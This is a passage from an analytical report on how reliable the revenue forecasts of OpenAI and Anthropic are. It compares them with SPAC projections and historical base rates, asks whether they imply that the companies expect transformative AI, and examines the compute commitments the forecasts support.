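The record is worse for companies that went public by merging with a blank-cheque company, or SPAC. A SPAC raises money from the public before it has any business, then looks for a private company to merge with. Its sponsor gets paid only if the merger goes through, so both the sponsor and the target want shareholders to like the forecasts. Companies could publish forecasts in these mergers because most lawyers thought the legal safe harbour covered the forecasts. The SEC increased the companies' liability in January 2024, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026).

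*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) examined twenty years of SPAC mergers. The companies met only 35% of the revenue forecasts that had come due, and the share was lower for forecasts that looked further ahead. They projected average growth of 116% a year, while companies that had recently gone public in the usual way grew by 41%. The average one-year projection would have ranked at the 86th percentile of those companies' actual growth, and the average five-year projection at the 97th.

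In the year after the merger, only 38% of the companies gave any guidance, and it covered seven months on average, compared with nearly four years before the merger. They evidently made the long forecasts to sell shares, not because they could predict that far ahead.

Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar (2023), in *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?*, measured the size of the errors in the first results after the merger. The median forecast was only about 5% too high, but the average was 119% too high, because some companies missed by enormous amounts. Most of those had forecast very fast growth from almost no sales. Divided into four equal groups by forecast growth, the companies had these averages:

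| Group | Forecast growth per year | Revenue in the year before the merger ($ million) | Excess of forecast over result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest growth | 8% | 670 | 26% |
| Second | 24% | 330 | 25% |
| Third | 57% | 161 | 44% |
| Fastest growth | 197% | 5 | 387% |

OpenAI's reported forecast of $105 billion for 2027 implies 200% growth over 2026, almost the same as the forecast growth of the fastest group, in the last row. But OpenAI's revenue is about seven thousand times that group's average and far higher than that of the group in the first row, so none of the groups is a close match.

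The forecasts also had a different audience. Dambra and colleagues found that small investors bought more when forecast growth was higher, but found no reliable sign that institutions did. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly showed their forecasts to institutions, which presumably discount them already. Discounting weakens the incentive to exaggerate, but a company may still exaggerate to offset the discount it expects.

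### How fast large companies have grown

Readers can also judge a forecast, whoever made it, by how often companies have grown as fast as it predicts. In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), who work at Morgan Stanley's fund-management business, examined how often American public companies grew at such rates from 1950 to 2024. They recommend starting from the base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases, and adjusting it as results arrive.

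Companies that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, in 2024 dollars, grew by 7.0% a year on average over the next five years, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points. OpenAI had sales of $3.7 billion in 2024 and forecast $145 billion for 2029, which is growth of 108% a year. That is

(108 − 7.0) ÷ 10.6 ≈ 9.5

standard deviations above the average. None of the nearly 18,900 five-year periods in the sample had growth that fast.

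Mauboussin and Callahan then repeated the exercise using OpenAI's larger 2025 sales. OpenAI's sales would have to grow 72.7% a year to get from $13 billion in 2025 to the $200 billion it forecast at the time for 2030. No company that started with sales of $10 billion to $15 billion had grown that fast in almost 3,700 periods, and no company that started with at least $6.5 billion had done so in more than 16,400.

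The two authors point out that growth rates don't follow a bell curve, under which 9.5 standard deviations would be practically impossible. About one company in a thousand grew by 55% to 60% a year, where a bell curve predicts almost none. Finding zero cases also doesn't mean the probability is zero. One common rule gives a probability of 1/(N + 2), where N is the number of past cases, and another gives 3/N. For 3,700 cases, these are 0.03% and 0.08%.

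Even those percentages are too precise, because the periods overlap and the 18,900 in the first sample come from only 2,229 companies. If we count each company once, the second rule gives 0.13%, which is still tiny. The bigger uncertainty is whether companies selling oil, cars and software since 1950 are a good guide to companies selling AI. Morgan Stanley's follow-up, *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026), acknowledges that base rates change and that nothing in the past rules out OpenAI's forecast. It also notes that many disruptive inventions have appeared since 1950, and that most of the fastest-growing companies grew that fast by buying other companies.

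Epoch AI made a similar comparison in October 2025, when OpenAI forecast that its revenue would grow from $13 billion to $100 billion in three years. Epoch found seven American companies in the past fifty years whose revenue had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion in less than a decade. Tesla and Meta took seven years, Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight, Walmart took nine, and Google took ten. Outside the United States, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, took five.

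The three-year comparison is somewhat arbitrary, because most of Nvidia's growth came in two years near the end, when its revenue slightly more than doubled each year, starting from about $28 billion. Epoch AI found only two other companies that doubled their revenue in a year from more than $10 billion. Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere Energy went from $16 billion to $33 billion in 2022, when natural gas prices jumped. Both companies' sales levelled off and then fell over the next two years.

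These comparisons became much less persuasive in 2026. OpenAI's revenue is set to grow 2.7-fold that year, from $13 billion to about $35 billion, which is faster than any of Epoch AI's three examples. Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months passed $10 billion around April. If it takes in $20 billion in the fourth quarter and then grows by 10% a quarter, its 2027 revenue will exceed $100 billion, less than two years after it passed $10 billion. Its revenue has grown by at least 47% in every quarter since the start of 2025.

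Even if Anthropic's sales stayed at their October 2026 pace until 2030, its revenue would have grown by 77% a year since 2025, more than six standard deviations above the average for companies that started at its size.

Battelle called OpenAI's early 2025 forecast of $129 billion in revenue for 2029 a fantasy because revenue would have to double every year for five years. Reaching that figure would now take growth of about 54% a year for the three years after 2026, which is still rare but no longer absurd.

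The objection that no company has ever grown this fast is now a weak one against forecasts of AI sales for the next year or two, because two companies have shown that AI sales can multiply very quickly. It is a better objection to forecasts for 2030, because neither company has shown that its sales can keep growing afterwards, and Gilead and Cheniere could not keep growing after their own rapid rises.

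### How outside forecasters did

Outsiders underestimated AI revenue too. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares eighteen months of forecasts with events. He reports that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. According to the data he uses, the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Their combined run rate is about $131 billion on the latest reported figures.

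Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic about AI progress in general, though this finding doesn't cover their sales forecasts. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to eighteen months. The companies were more pessimistic about revenue than the superforecasters were. Their projections around the end of 2025 implied a combined run rate of only about $73 billion for the end of 2026. A chief executive can therefore be too optimistic about AI in interviews while the finance department sends investors revenue projections that are much too low.

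*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of extremely fast AI progress, also underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have a run rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion by Todd's count. But its other predictions were too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to 75%. A reader who correctly judged the scenario too aggressive about technology would therefore have been wrong to lower its revenue forecast as well.

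Some forecasts were too low, but Todd thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Forecasters can do well on narrower questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%.

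A wide forecast range can contain the actual result even when the central estimate is wrong. In May 2025, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2025) predicted that OpenAI would have a run rate of $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% chance of it falling between $11 billion and $70 billion. OpenAI passed $39 billion in the late summer of 2026, so the central estimate was far too low, but the run rate was still within the range in November.

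### A method for weighing a new forecast

These findings suggest a way to handle the next leaked figure:

1. Find out what it measures, when the company made it, and whether it is a base case, a best case or a target.
2. Convert it to recognised revenue for a stated year, because a run rate can be twice the year's revenue.
3. Ask who gains if people believe it, and what they were selling when it became public.
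4. Compare it with current sales and calculate the growth that it still requires.
5. Apply a discount that grows with the horizon.
6. State a range instead of a single number.

The discount has to grow because errors compound. Suppose that each year's growth factor turns out to be a fraction d of the one in the forecast. After h years,

expected result = forecast × dʰ.

The biotechnology companies' five-year forecasts were 305% too high, or 4.05 times the result. That gives a yearly discount factor of d = (1 ÷ 4.05)^(1/5), or about 0.76. Applying it leaves 76% of a forecast for one year ahead, 57% for two years, 43% for three and 25% for five. The retailers' five-year forecasts give a d of about 0.99, or almost no discount. The European companies' 22% overestimate gives a d of 0.82 for one year.

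For OpenAI and Anthropic, d has been above 1 for full-year revenue up to two years ahead, but there are no results yet from which to calculate it over longer horizons. OpenAI's February 2026 forecast of $284 billion for 2030 was made nearly five years ahead, so the biotechnology discount reduces it to about $70 billion, only 40% above OpenAI's run rate in November 2026. A range from $70 billion to the undiscounted $284 billion is too wide to be much help to an investor, but narrowing it would require evidence that nobody has yet.

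### OpenAI's $105 billion for 2027

The $105 billion forecast became public on 1 December 2026. EconoTimes did not define the figure, but dpa-AFX's *Presse* (2026), a German news-agency report, describes it as the revenue OpenAI is aiming for in the coming year, which sounds like a target for recognised revenue. It is close to the $100 billion Altman suggested for 2027 in the podcast interview that Ma reported. The finance department may have come to agree with its chief executive, or he may have set the goal.

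It is unclear whether OpenAI made the forecast before its sales levelled off, or whether the forecast includes partner sales that its current revenue figure excludes. If it does, part of the forecast growth would come from a change in accounting.

OpenAI had a strong reason to present a high figure, since it was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That valuation is 20 times the 2027 revenue of $62 billion it had forecast in February, but only 12 times the newer figure of $105 billion. Only weeks before, in October, OpenAI had also forecast a $70 billion run rate, which Rao (2026), in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*, describes as an attempt to calm investors. OpenAI was well short of that run rate by the end of November.

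Current sales are better documented. OpenAI told investors that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. If OpenAI starts 2027 at its November run rate of about $50 billion and multiplies that by G over the year, the formula for steady growth gives

revenue = $50 billion × (G − 1) / ln G.

To reach $105 billion in revenue, the run rate would have to grow about 3.8-fold over the year, to $190 billion by the end of December 2027.

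The answer to whether that is likely depends on which companies one compares OpenAI with:

| Growth during 2027 matches | G | Revenue in 2027 ($ billion) | Share of $105 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average American company with $8 billion to $12 billion of sales | 1.06 | 51 | 49% |
| Average recently listed company | 1.41 | 60 | 57% |
| A doubling, roughly Nvidia's best years | 2.00 | 72 | 69% |
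| OpenAI in 2026 | 2.34 | 79 | 75% |
| OpenAI's trend in 2024 and 2025 | 3.00 | 91 | 87% |
| Anthropic between May and October 2026 | 3.50 | 100 | 95% |
| Anthropic in 2025 | 9.00 | 182 | 173% |

A base rate from ordinary companies would put 2027 revenue between $51 billion and $72 billion, and even the top of that range would require growth that hardly any large company has achieved. The range rises to between $79 billion and $182 billion with a base rate from AI companies since 2023, and $105 billion would not be unusual.

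The last row is the least relevant, because Anthropic started 2025 with a run rate of only $1 billion. The row above it is a better match, because Anthropic's run rate in late May 2026 was $47 billion, close to OpenAI's now. It reached $81 billion by the end of October, an annual pace of about 3.5x. If OpenAI kept up that pace for a full year, it would still fall slightly short of $105 billion.

OpenAI's growth in 2026 is the most reasonable starting point, and it gives about $80 billion. Annual revenue grew by a factor of 3.7 in 2024, 3.5 in 2025 and about 2.7 in 2026, and $80 billion would continue that decline with a factor of 2.3 the following year. The recent plateau is a reason to go lower, but not much lower, because OpenAI's growth has come in bursts before. Applying the biotechnology discount of 0.76 to $105 billion also gives $80 billion, although the close match is partly luck.

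A reasonable range for OpenAI is $55 billion to $115 billion. It would reach the bottom if its run rate grew only 20% during the year, and the top if it grew slightly faster than Anthropic did from the same size. If the range has a four-in-five chance of containing the result, and errors in either direction are equally likely in percentage terms, OpenAI has about a one-in-six chance of reaching $105 billion. These odds are a judgement, and someone who gives more weight to the AI companies' record could fairly put them at one in three.

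If $105 billion is instead a run rate for the end of 2027, the required growth would be slower than OpenAI's in 2026, and the forecast would need little or no discount. Finding out which measure OpenAI used is therefore more useful than refining the discount.

A leaked run rate in the summer of 2027 would help show how much revenue OpenAI is heading for that year. With steady growth, its run rate at the end of June should be about $97 billion if revenue is on track for $105 billion, and about $77 billion if it is on track for $80 billion.

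## Whether the forecasts show that companies expect transformative AI

The leaders of frontier AI companies predict that AI will be able to do most intellectual work within a few years, but their revenue forecasts describe ordinary, if very large, businesses. In February 2026, OpenAI forecast revenue of $284 billion for 2030, which is less than half of Walmart's annual sales. Some critics conclude that either the predictions or the forecasts do not express what the companies believe. If so, the forecasts might show when the companies really expect transformative AI, which would change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did.

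People have made this argument online since at least 2025. The best-documented version is the one the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel put to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in February 2026. Patel noted that people earn roughly $50 trillion a year in wages, so AI that could do their work should be worth trillions. He asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute if Amodei expected such AI in one to three years. He also asked why it planned to become profitable in 2028, when he thought it should want to invest every dollar. Patel thought Anthropic's plans would suit someone who expected trillions of dollars of value in about ten years. Amodei said that was not his view.

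### Predictions and forecasts from the same months

| Date | Public prediction | Company's revenue forecast at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Altman: superintelligence is possible in a few thousand days | $100 billion in 2029 |
| January 2025 | Altman: OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI | $125 billion in 2029, $174 billion in 2030 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | $12 billion (base case) or $34.5 billion (best case) in 2027 |
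| October 2025 | Altman: OpenAI is betting that AI can automate science | $60 billion in 2027, $100 billion in 2028 |
| February 2026 | Amodei: even odds within one to three years, and trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030 | up to $55 billion in 2027 and $148 billion in 2029 |

(AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

Altman's predictions are too vague to contradict OpenAI's forecasts. Two thousand days from September 2024 is March 2030, after the last year in that month's forecast. Knowing how to build AGI is also different from having built it. His bet on automating science, which Ma reported, had no date. At about the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave an internal goal of automating AI research by March 2028 but warned that it could be quite wrong.

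Anthropic's prediction was more specific, with "powerful AI" meaning, among other things, systems that match or beat Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that the company's wording varied. Anthropic wrote in a blog post that it expected powerful AI by early 2027, but its formal submission to the White House said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. A base case of $12 billion in revenue for 2027 is odd if Anthropic expected powerful AI by early that year, but not if it only considered that possible. Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and proposed judging the prediction in July 2027.

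The clearest conflict is in February 2026. If "trillions" means at least $2 trillion a year for the whole industry, Anthropic's best case for 2029 was about 7% of that, and OpenAI's forecast for that year was probably under $200 billion. Other companies would have to make more than four fifths of the $2 trillion in sales, even though Anthropic and OpenAI were the leading sellers.

Forecasts for 2028 can't settle whether companies expect transformative AI, because Amodei doesn't expect trillions of dollars in revenue by then. In the slowest scenario he considered plausible, revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions by 2028, powerful AI arrives that year, and revenue reaches the trillions by 2030. Anthropic's later forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028 fits that scenario well.

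Forecasts that assume transformative AI should eventually show growth speeding up. Amodei told Patel that powerful AI might let a company's revenue grow three- to fivefold a year, or even tenfold, from a base of hundreds of billions. Growth slows in every known multi-year forecast for OpenAI and Anthropic. Even Goldman Sachs, whose forecast of Anthropic's 2029 revenue is three times the company's own best case from early 2026, expects growth to fall from 162% in 2027 to 55% in 2030.

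### Revenue in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gives revenue figures for a world in which transformative AI arrives quickly. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at the leading company in early 2027 and surpasses the best humans at every intellectual task within about a year. Dean (2025) projected that company's revenue in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. The run rates in the table come from Lifland and Kokotajlo and, for mid-2027, from FutureSearch, which worked on parts of the scenario. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

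| | Leading company in *AI 2027* | Actual figure or current forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | 14 | 13.1 (OpenAI) |
| Run rate at the end of 2025 | 18 | about 21 (OpenAI) |
| Revenue in 2026 | 45 | about 53 (Anthropic, estimated) |
| Run rate at the end of 2026 | 55 | 81 on 31 October (Anthropic) |
| Run rate in mid-2027 | 100 | about 130 (Anthropic, if it meets Goldman's forecast for the year) |
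| Revenue in 2027 | 140 | 136 (Goldman on Anthropic) or 105 (OpenAI, measure undefined) |

(The scenario's two figures for 2026 don't fit together. A run rate that rises steadily from $18 billion to $55 billion would bring in only about $33 billion over the year. Anthropic is ahead of either figure.)

Goldman's 2027 forecast of $136 billion is within 3% of the revenue in a scenario where superintelligence arrives that year. The forecast is therefore consistent with either an ordinary year or one in which AI starts to surpass its makers, so it isn't evidence that Goldman or Anthropic expects an ordinary year.

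The match is less impressive than it looks, though, because Dean extrapolated from OpenAI's growth in 2023 and 2024 instead of estimating what superhuman AI would be worth. He let the growth slow gradually and assumed that customers would pay well for AI agents that can replace remote workers. The scenario's most extreme economic changes, such as factories in which robots build more robots, begin in 2028.

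The comparison also shows that revenue follows technical progress only loosely. During 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo pushed back the date by which they expected transformative AI, even though revenue was slightly ahead of their scenario.

### Why a believer might forecast ordinary sales

Amodei's main reply to Patel was that customers adopt AI more slowly than it improves. He was fairly sure of the technology but less sure how soon revenue would follow. He thought it might take one or two years, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long. A programmer can start using Claude Code at once, but big companies still adopt it months later than start-ups do because lawyers, security staff and several layers of managers have to approve it. A cure designed by AI would still have to be tested in trials and manufactured.

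Patel considers slow adoption an excuse for models that can't yet do the job, because a new AI worker could read a company's files in minutes and companies already hire people, who are much harder to recruit and train. This is a good argument against expecting adoption to take many years. Anthropic's existing customers raised their spending about ninefold in a year, so businesses can move quickly when a product works. Slow adoption is a good explanation for modest forecasts up to 2028, but a weaker one for 2030, because Amodei's own prediction already allows for slow adoption.

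Compute limits sales too. A company can't sell work that it has no chips to perform, and an OpenAI spokesman said in late 2025 that demand exceeded the available supply, according to Fortune (2025). Altman also warned that revenue could fall short of forecasts if OpenAI didn't get enough capacity. But scarce compute that did the work of top scientists should earn more per chip. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, then on OpenAI's February 2026 revenue forecast

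2025: $13.1 billion ÷ 1.9 gigawatts ≈ $6.9 billion per gigawatt,

2027: $62 billion ÷ 12 gigawatts ≈ $5.2 billion per gigawatt.

So OpenAI apparently expected each gigawatt to bring in about a quarter less. (On the newer forecast of $105 billion it would bring in about a quarter more, which is still not much for a workforce of geniuses.)

Low sales per gigawatt could mean that the company plans to keep more of its compute for itself. If AI can speed up AI research, its most valuable use may be inside the company that built it, where it brings in no revenue at first. Dean expects the leading company to move compute from customers to research for this reason. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, automating AI research is the core of the business plan. A company with such a plan would forecast modest sales and heavy losses.

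OpenAI's forecasts look like those of a company that expects transformative AI, but Anthropic's did not until recently. Fortune reported in November 2025 that Anthropic expected its cash burn to fall to 9% of revenue in 2027, the year by which it had said powerful AI would exist. A few months later, the company put off the date at which it expected to stop burning cash, according to Muppidi in *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%*. Goldman now expects Anthropic's cash outflow to equal 48% of revenue in 2027. Anthropic may have become more confident about AI, or it may have found that it costs more to compete than it had hoped.

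Competition could also pass most of the gains to customers. Suppose AI did a tenth of the world's paid work, a share that now costs $5 trillion a year in wages, and competition pushed the price down to 5% of those wages. The sellers would share $250 billion of revenue, less than OpenAI alone expects in 2030, even though the economy would have changed enormously. This possibility is the best reason not to treat modest revenue as proof of modest technology. Amodei expects three or four companies to dominate AI, as in cloud computing, with profit margins that are neither huge nor zero. But competition can't explain the conflict in his case, because he predicted trillions in revenue, not just in benefits.

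Companies may also give investors lower figures than they believe, because investors would find the real ones absurd or would punish a miss. There is some direct evidence of this. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's run rate might grow tenfold again in 2026, from about $10 billion to $100 billion, though he guessed that growth would slow somewhat. Steady growth on that path would bring in

($100 billion − $10 billion) ÷ ln 10 ≈ $39 billion

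for the year, more than twice the $18 billion in Anthropic's best case. The best case therefore left out an outcome that the chief executive took seriously, and that now looks close to what will happen.

But companies are willing to give investors enormous numbers. SpaceX told investors that its potential market in AI alone was worth $26.5 trillion. A market size has no deadline, so a company can't miss it. If a company forecast $2 trillion in revenue for 2030, investors would be able to judge the company against that number every year until then.

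### A small chance of an enormous outcome

A single forecast can also leave out an outcome that matters more than everything in it. Imagine a company that sees two possibilities for 2030. There is a 90% chance that AI remains a useful tool and the company takes in $200 billion, and a 10% chance that AI does most intellectual work and the company takes in $5 trillion. The most likely revenue is $200 billion, but the average is

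0.9 × $200 billion + 0.1 × $5,000 billion = $680 billion.

If the company reports a base case, it will report $200 billion whether the chance of the enormous outcome is 1% or 49%, although the average rises from $248 billion to about $2.6 trillion. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from a base case about how likely the company thinks transformative AI is, as long as the company puts the chance below 50%.

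If OpenAI's $284 billion forecast for 2030 were an average of these two outcomes, the chance of the larger one could be only about 1.8%. It isn't clear from the leaks whether the figure is an average or a most likely value.

Forecasters can leave out a likely event in the same way. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who picks the most likely event for every month will never include it. Yet over three years the chance that it happens at least once is

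1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 67%.

A finance team can make the same mistake without intending to mislead anyone if it builds a forecast quarter by quarter and chooses the most likely growth each time.

This explanation fits an executive who thinks transformative AI by 2030 is possible but unlikely. It doesn't fit Amodei, who gives powerful AI even odds within three years, unless he also expects revenue to lag. It also fails to explain the best cases. A best case ought to include an outcome with a one-in-ten chance, and Anthropic's for 2029 was only $148 billion. Either Anthropic doesn't use the term that way, or its finance department thought powerful AI less likely than its chief executive did. A company selling shares also has a reason to tell investors about the enormous outcome, since they would gain from it too.

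### What evidence would separate the explanations

The most useful document would be the full set of scenarios behind a forecast, with a probability for each. If a company gave a 15% chance to revenue of $3 trillion in 2030, the scenarios would show this, while the published figure would not. If its most optimistic scenario was $400 billion, that would be good evidence that its forecasters did not expect transformative AI, or expected customers to keep nearly all the benefit.

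Compute orders are harder to interpret. Amodei said that he could not order $1 trillion a year of compute for the end of 2027, even though Anthropic's revenue could pay for it after another two years of tenfold growth. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, the run rate would be $250 billion by then, and the order would bankrupt the company. A small order is therefore weak evidence that a company doesn't expect fast progress. An order much larger than its forecast revenue could pay for is stronger evidence that it does, especially if it can't cancel the order or resell the capacity.

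One way to test whether a company is keeping its best systems for itself is to look at how it divides its compute. If the share for research grew while customers were waiting for capacity, that would mean managers value the research more than the sales they are giving up. Falling prices alongside rapidly growing use would support the view that competition is leading companies to pass the gains to customers.

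Executives' pay could also be evidence of what they believe, if they would lose money by being wrong. If a chief executive gave up ordinary shares for a larger number that they would receive only if revenue passed $1 trillion by 2030, it would be hard to dismiss the forecast as marketing. A bonus on top of normal pay would be much weaker evidence, because the executive would lose nothing by missing the target.

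### How far a forecast should move an estimate

Some people argue in the opposite direction, from fast revenue growth to early transformative AI. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. If it grew tenfold every year, it would reach roughly $90 billion at the end of 2026, $900 billion at the end of 2027 and $9 trillion at the end of 2028. Selling that much would require using AI in almost every part of the economy, so they conclude that transformative AI should arrive by then.

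The argument's weak step is assuming that growth will continue. Revenue can reach $9 trillion that quickly only if AI becomes able to do most work, so any reason to doubt that is also a reason to doubt that the trend will hold. Past growth is some evidence that AI is becoming more useful, but it doesn't show that the remaining obstacles will be overcome in time. Earlier in the trend, revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars wouldn't require transformative AI, since Walmart sells more than $600 billion of goods a year without it.

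Redwood Research's predictions show that a forecaster can expect high AI revenue while thinking powerful AI is unlikely to arrive soon. One article gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance, but expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $100 billion by May 2027. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that level in July 2026, ten months early. Redwood's forecaster planned to revise the 6% estimate according to how much AI was speeding up engineers and how long a task it could finish, which measure progress more directly than sales do.

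A forecast for 2027 or 2028 should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. Nearly the same revenue appears in a bank's sales pitch and in *AI 2027*. A forecast for 2030 deserves a little more weight. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance to transformative AI by 2030, then learns that a company expects its growth to slow steadily until that year. If companies would produce such a forecast 90% of the time when transformative AI is not coming, and 70% of the time when it is, the reader's new estimate is

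(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 25%.

The 90% and 70% are judgements. They are close together because a company has many reasons to forecast ordinary sales whatever it believes, and because the people who write revenue forecasts don't know when the technology will arrive either. A forecast in which growth sped up after 2028 and revenue reached the trillions would justify a bigger change, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have made such a forecast. But a company trying to sell shares at a very high price might produce one too.

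## How revenue forecasts support spending on computing

Frontier AI companies commit money based on their revenue forecasts years before they learn whether the forecasts were right. Investors value a company partly on its expected sales, and a higher valuation lets it raise more money for the same ownership stake. The company relies on that money and the expected sales when it signs contracts for compute, which it has to pay for even if the sales fall short.

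OpenAI went through most of these steps in one week of February 2026. On 20 February, Ghaffary reported that the company was telling investors to expect more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030 and about $600 billion of infrastructure spending by then. A week later, OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that it was raising $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, along with compute deals with Amazon and Nvidia. The investors were buying about 13% of the company. If OpenAI had forecast half as much revenue and investors had halved the valuation in response, the same 13% would have raised $55 billion.

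A company has to order compute before it makes the sales that compute will serve, because a data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, as Amodei told Patel. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (August 2026) describes an agreement that gives OpenAI up to about 8 gigawatts of capacity in Pike County, Ohio, with the first 0.8 gigawatts expected by 2028. OpenAI therefore had to guess what its customers would want two years later. The contracts are long because data centre builders usually borrow, and lenders want a tenant who has promised to pay for years.

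### What Anthropic has signed

Reporters drew very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments from versions of the same prospectus:

| Total ($ billion) | Version | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| up to 750 | Draft, October 2026 | All partners, with up to 150 still under negotiation |
| 542 to 567 | Prospectus, 26 October | 417 in contracts, plus 125 to 150 of further capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
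| 630 | Prospectus, 26 October | Seven service agreements and equipment leases |
| about 800 | Prospectus, 26 October | All partners |
| 895.4 | Amendment, 2 November | Purchase and lease obligations |
| 900.9 | Amendment, 10 November | Purchase and lease obligations |

The $630 billion is Tully's count, and the $800 billion comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Much of the difference is probably one large purchase of Google's AI chips (TPUs). A week earlier, Parekh broke down the draft total, which included up to $150 billion still under negotiation, apparently for the extra TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to use from 2028 to 2031. Without that $150 billion, the $800 billion falls to about $650 billion, close to Tully's figure.

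Forlini (2026) gives the lowest total in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. She dates the $417 billion of contracts to 31 December 2025, but Anthropic signed with Google in March 2026 and with Amazon in April. The prospectus was more likely listing contracts signed after that date. Forlini also describes $125.2 billion of rent for data centres that Anthropic will equip itself, but her total apparently leaves this out.

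The amended total of $895.4 billion excludes the extra TPU capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Adding it would bring the total above $1 trillion. The rest of the increase since October is harder to trace, but some of it is new business. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google rose from $111 billion in the draft to $121.3 billion in the amendment, and those to Microsoft rose from $31 billion to $44.9 billion.

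About 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, cannot be cancelled. Anthropic's contract with Amazon, for example, requires at least $110 billion of spending by April 2036. If Anthropic uses less, it pays the difference, and it can end the contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. The contract with Microsoft is a little looser, since Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

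SpaceX's terms were much looser, at least at first. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which describes a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. By October the SpaceX deals had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. If the later deals have the same notice period, the SpaceX deals together make up more than half of the $189 billion that Anthropic can cancel.

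### Whether Anthropic's sales can cover its contracts

Anthropic's computing commitments come due over many years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

The $451.6 billion is spread over four and a quarter years, or about $106 billion a year. At the third quarter's ratio of $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute, the contracts would support average revenue of

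$106 billion × 1.72 ≈ $183 billion a year.

The middle of the period is late 2028, and Anthropic forecasts $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, so the contracts it has signed roughly fit its own forecast. They fall far short of Goldman Sachs's forecast, in which Anthropic spends nearly $400 billion on compute in 2030 alone. Anthropic would have to sign many more contracts to make that possible.

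Anthropic could probably meet its obligations to the end of 2030 even if its sales stopped growing. At the October run rate of $81 billion, it would take in about $344 billion by then. It also had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since sold about $120 billion of shares. These add up to roughly $596 billion. After paying for its compute contracts, Anthropic would have about $144 billion left for salaries, cloud partners' commissions and everything else.

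If Anthropic's sales fell back to $47 billion a year, their level in May 2026, the compute bill alone would use up all its money by the end of 2030. Losing two fifths of its sales would be a large drop, but it is possible because most customers pay by usage. Anthropic would also still have about $449 billion to pay from 2031 onward.

### What OpenAI has announced and what it plans

The totals reported for OpenAI mix announcements, plans and contracts:

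| Total | When it became public | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Late 2025 | About eight years | Announced infrastructure deals |
| about $600 billion | February 2026 | To 2030 | Planned spending on compute |
| $750 billion | July 2026 | To 2030 | Planned spending on compute, revised |
| $856 billion | September 2026 | 2026 to 2030 | Compute and infrastructure, in a presentation from July |

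The $1.4 trillion reflects the cost of building everything OpenAI had announced. Epoch AI estimates about $1.3 trillion for just three deals, with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. The deals cover 26 gigawatts, and a data centre costs about $50 billion per gigawatt to build. But OpenAI doesn't have to pay all of that itself or at once. If a landlord builds the data centre, OpenAI pays rent over many years.

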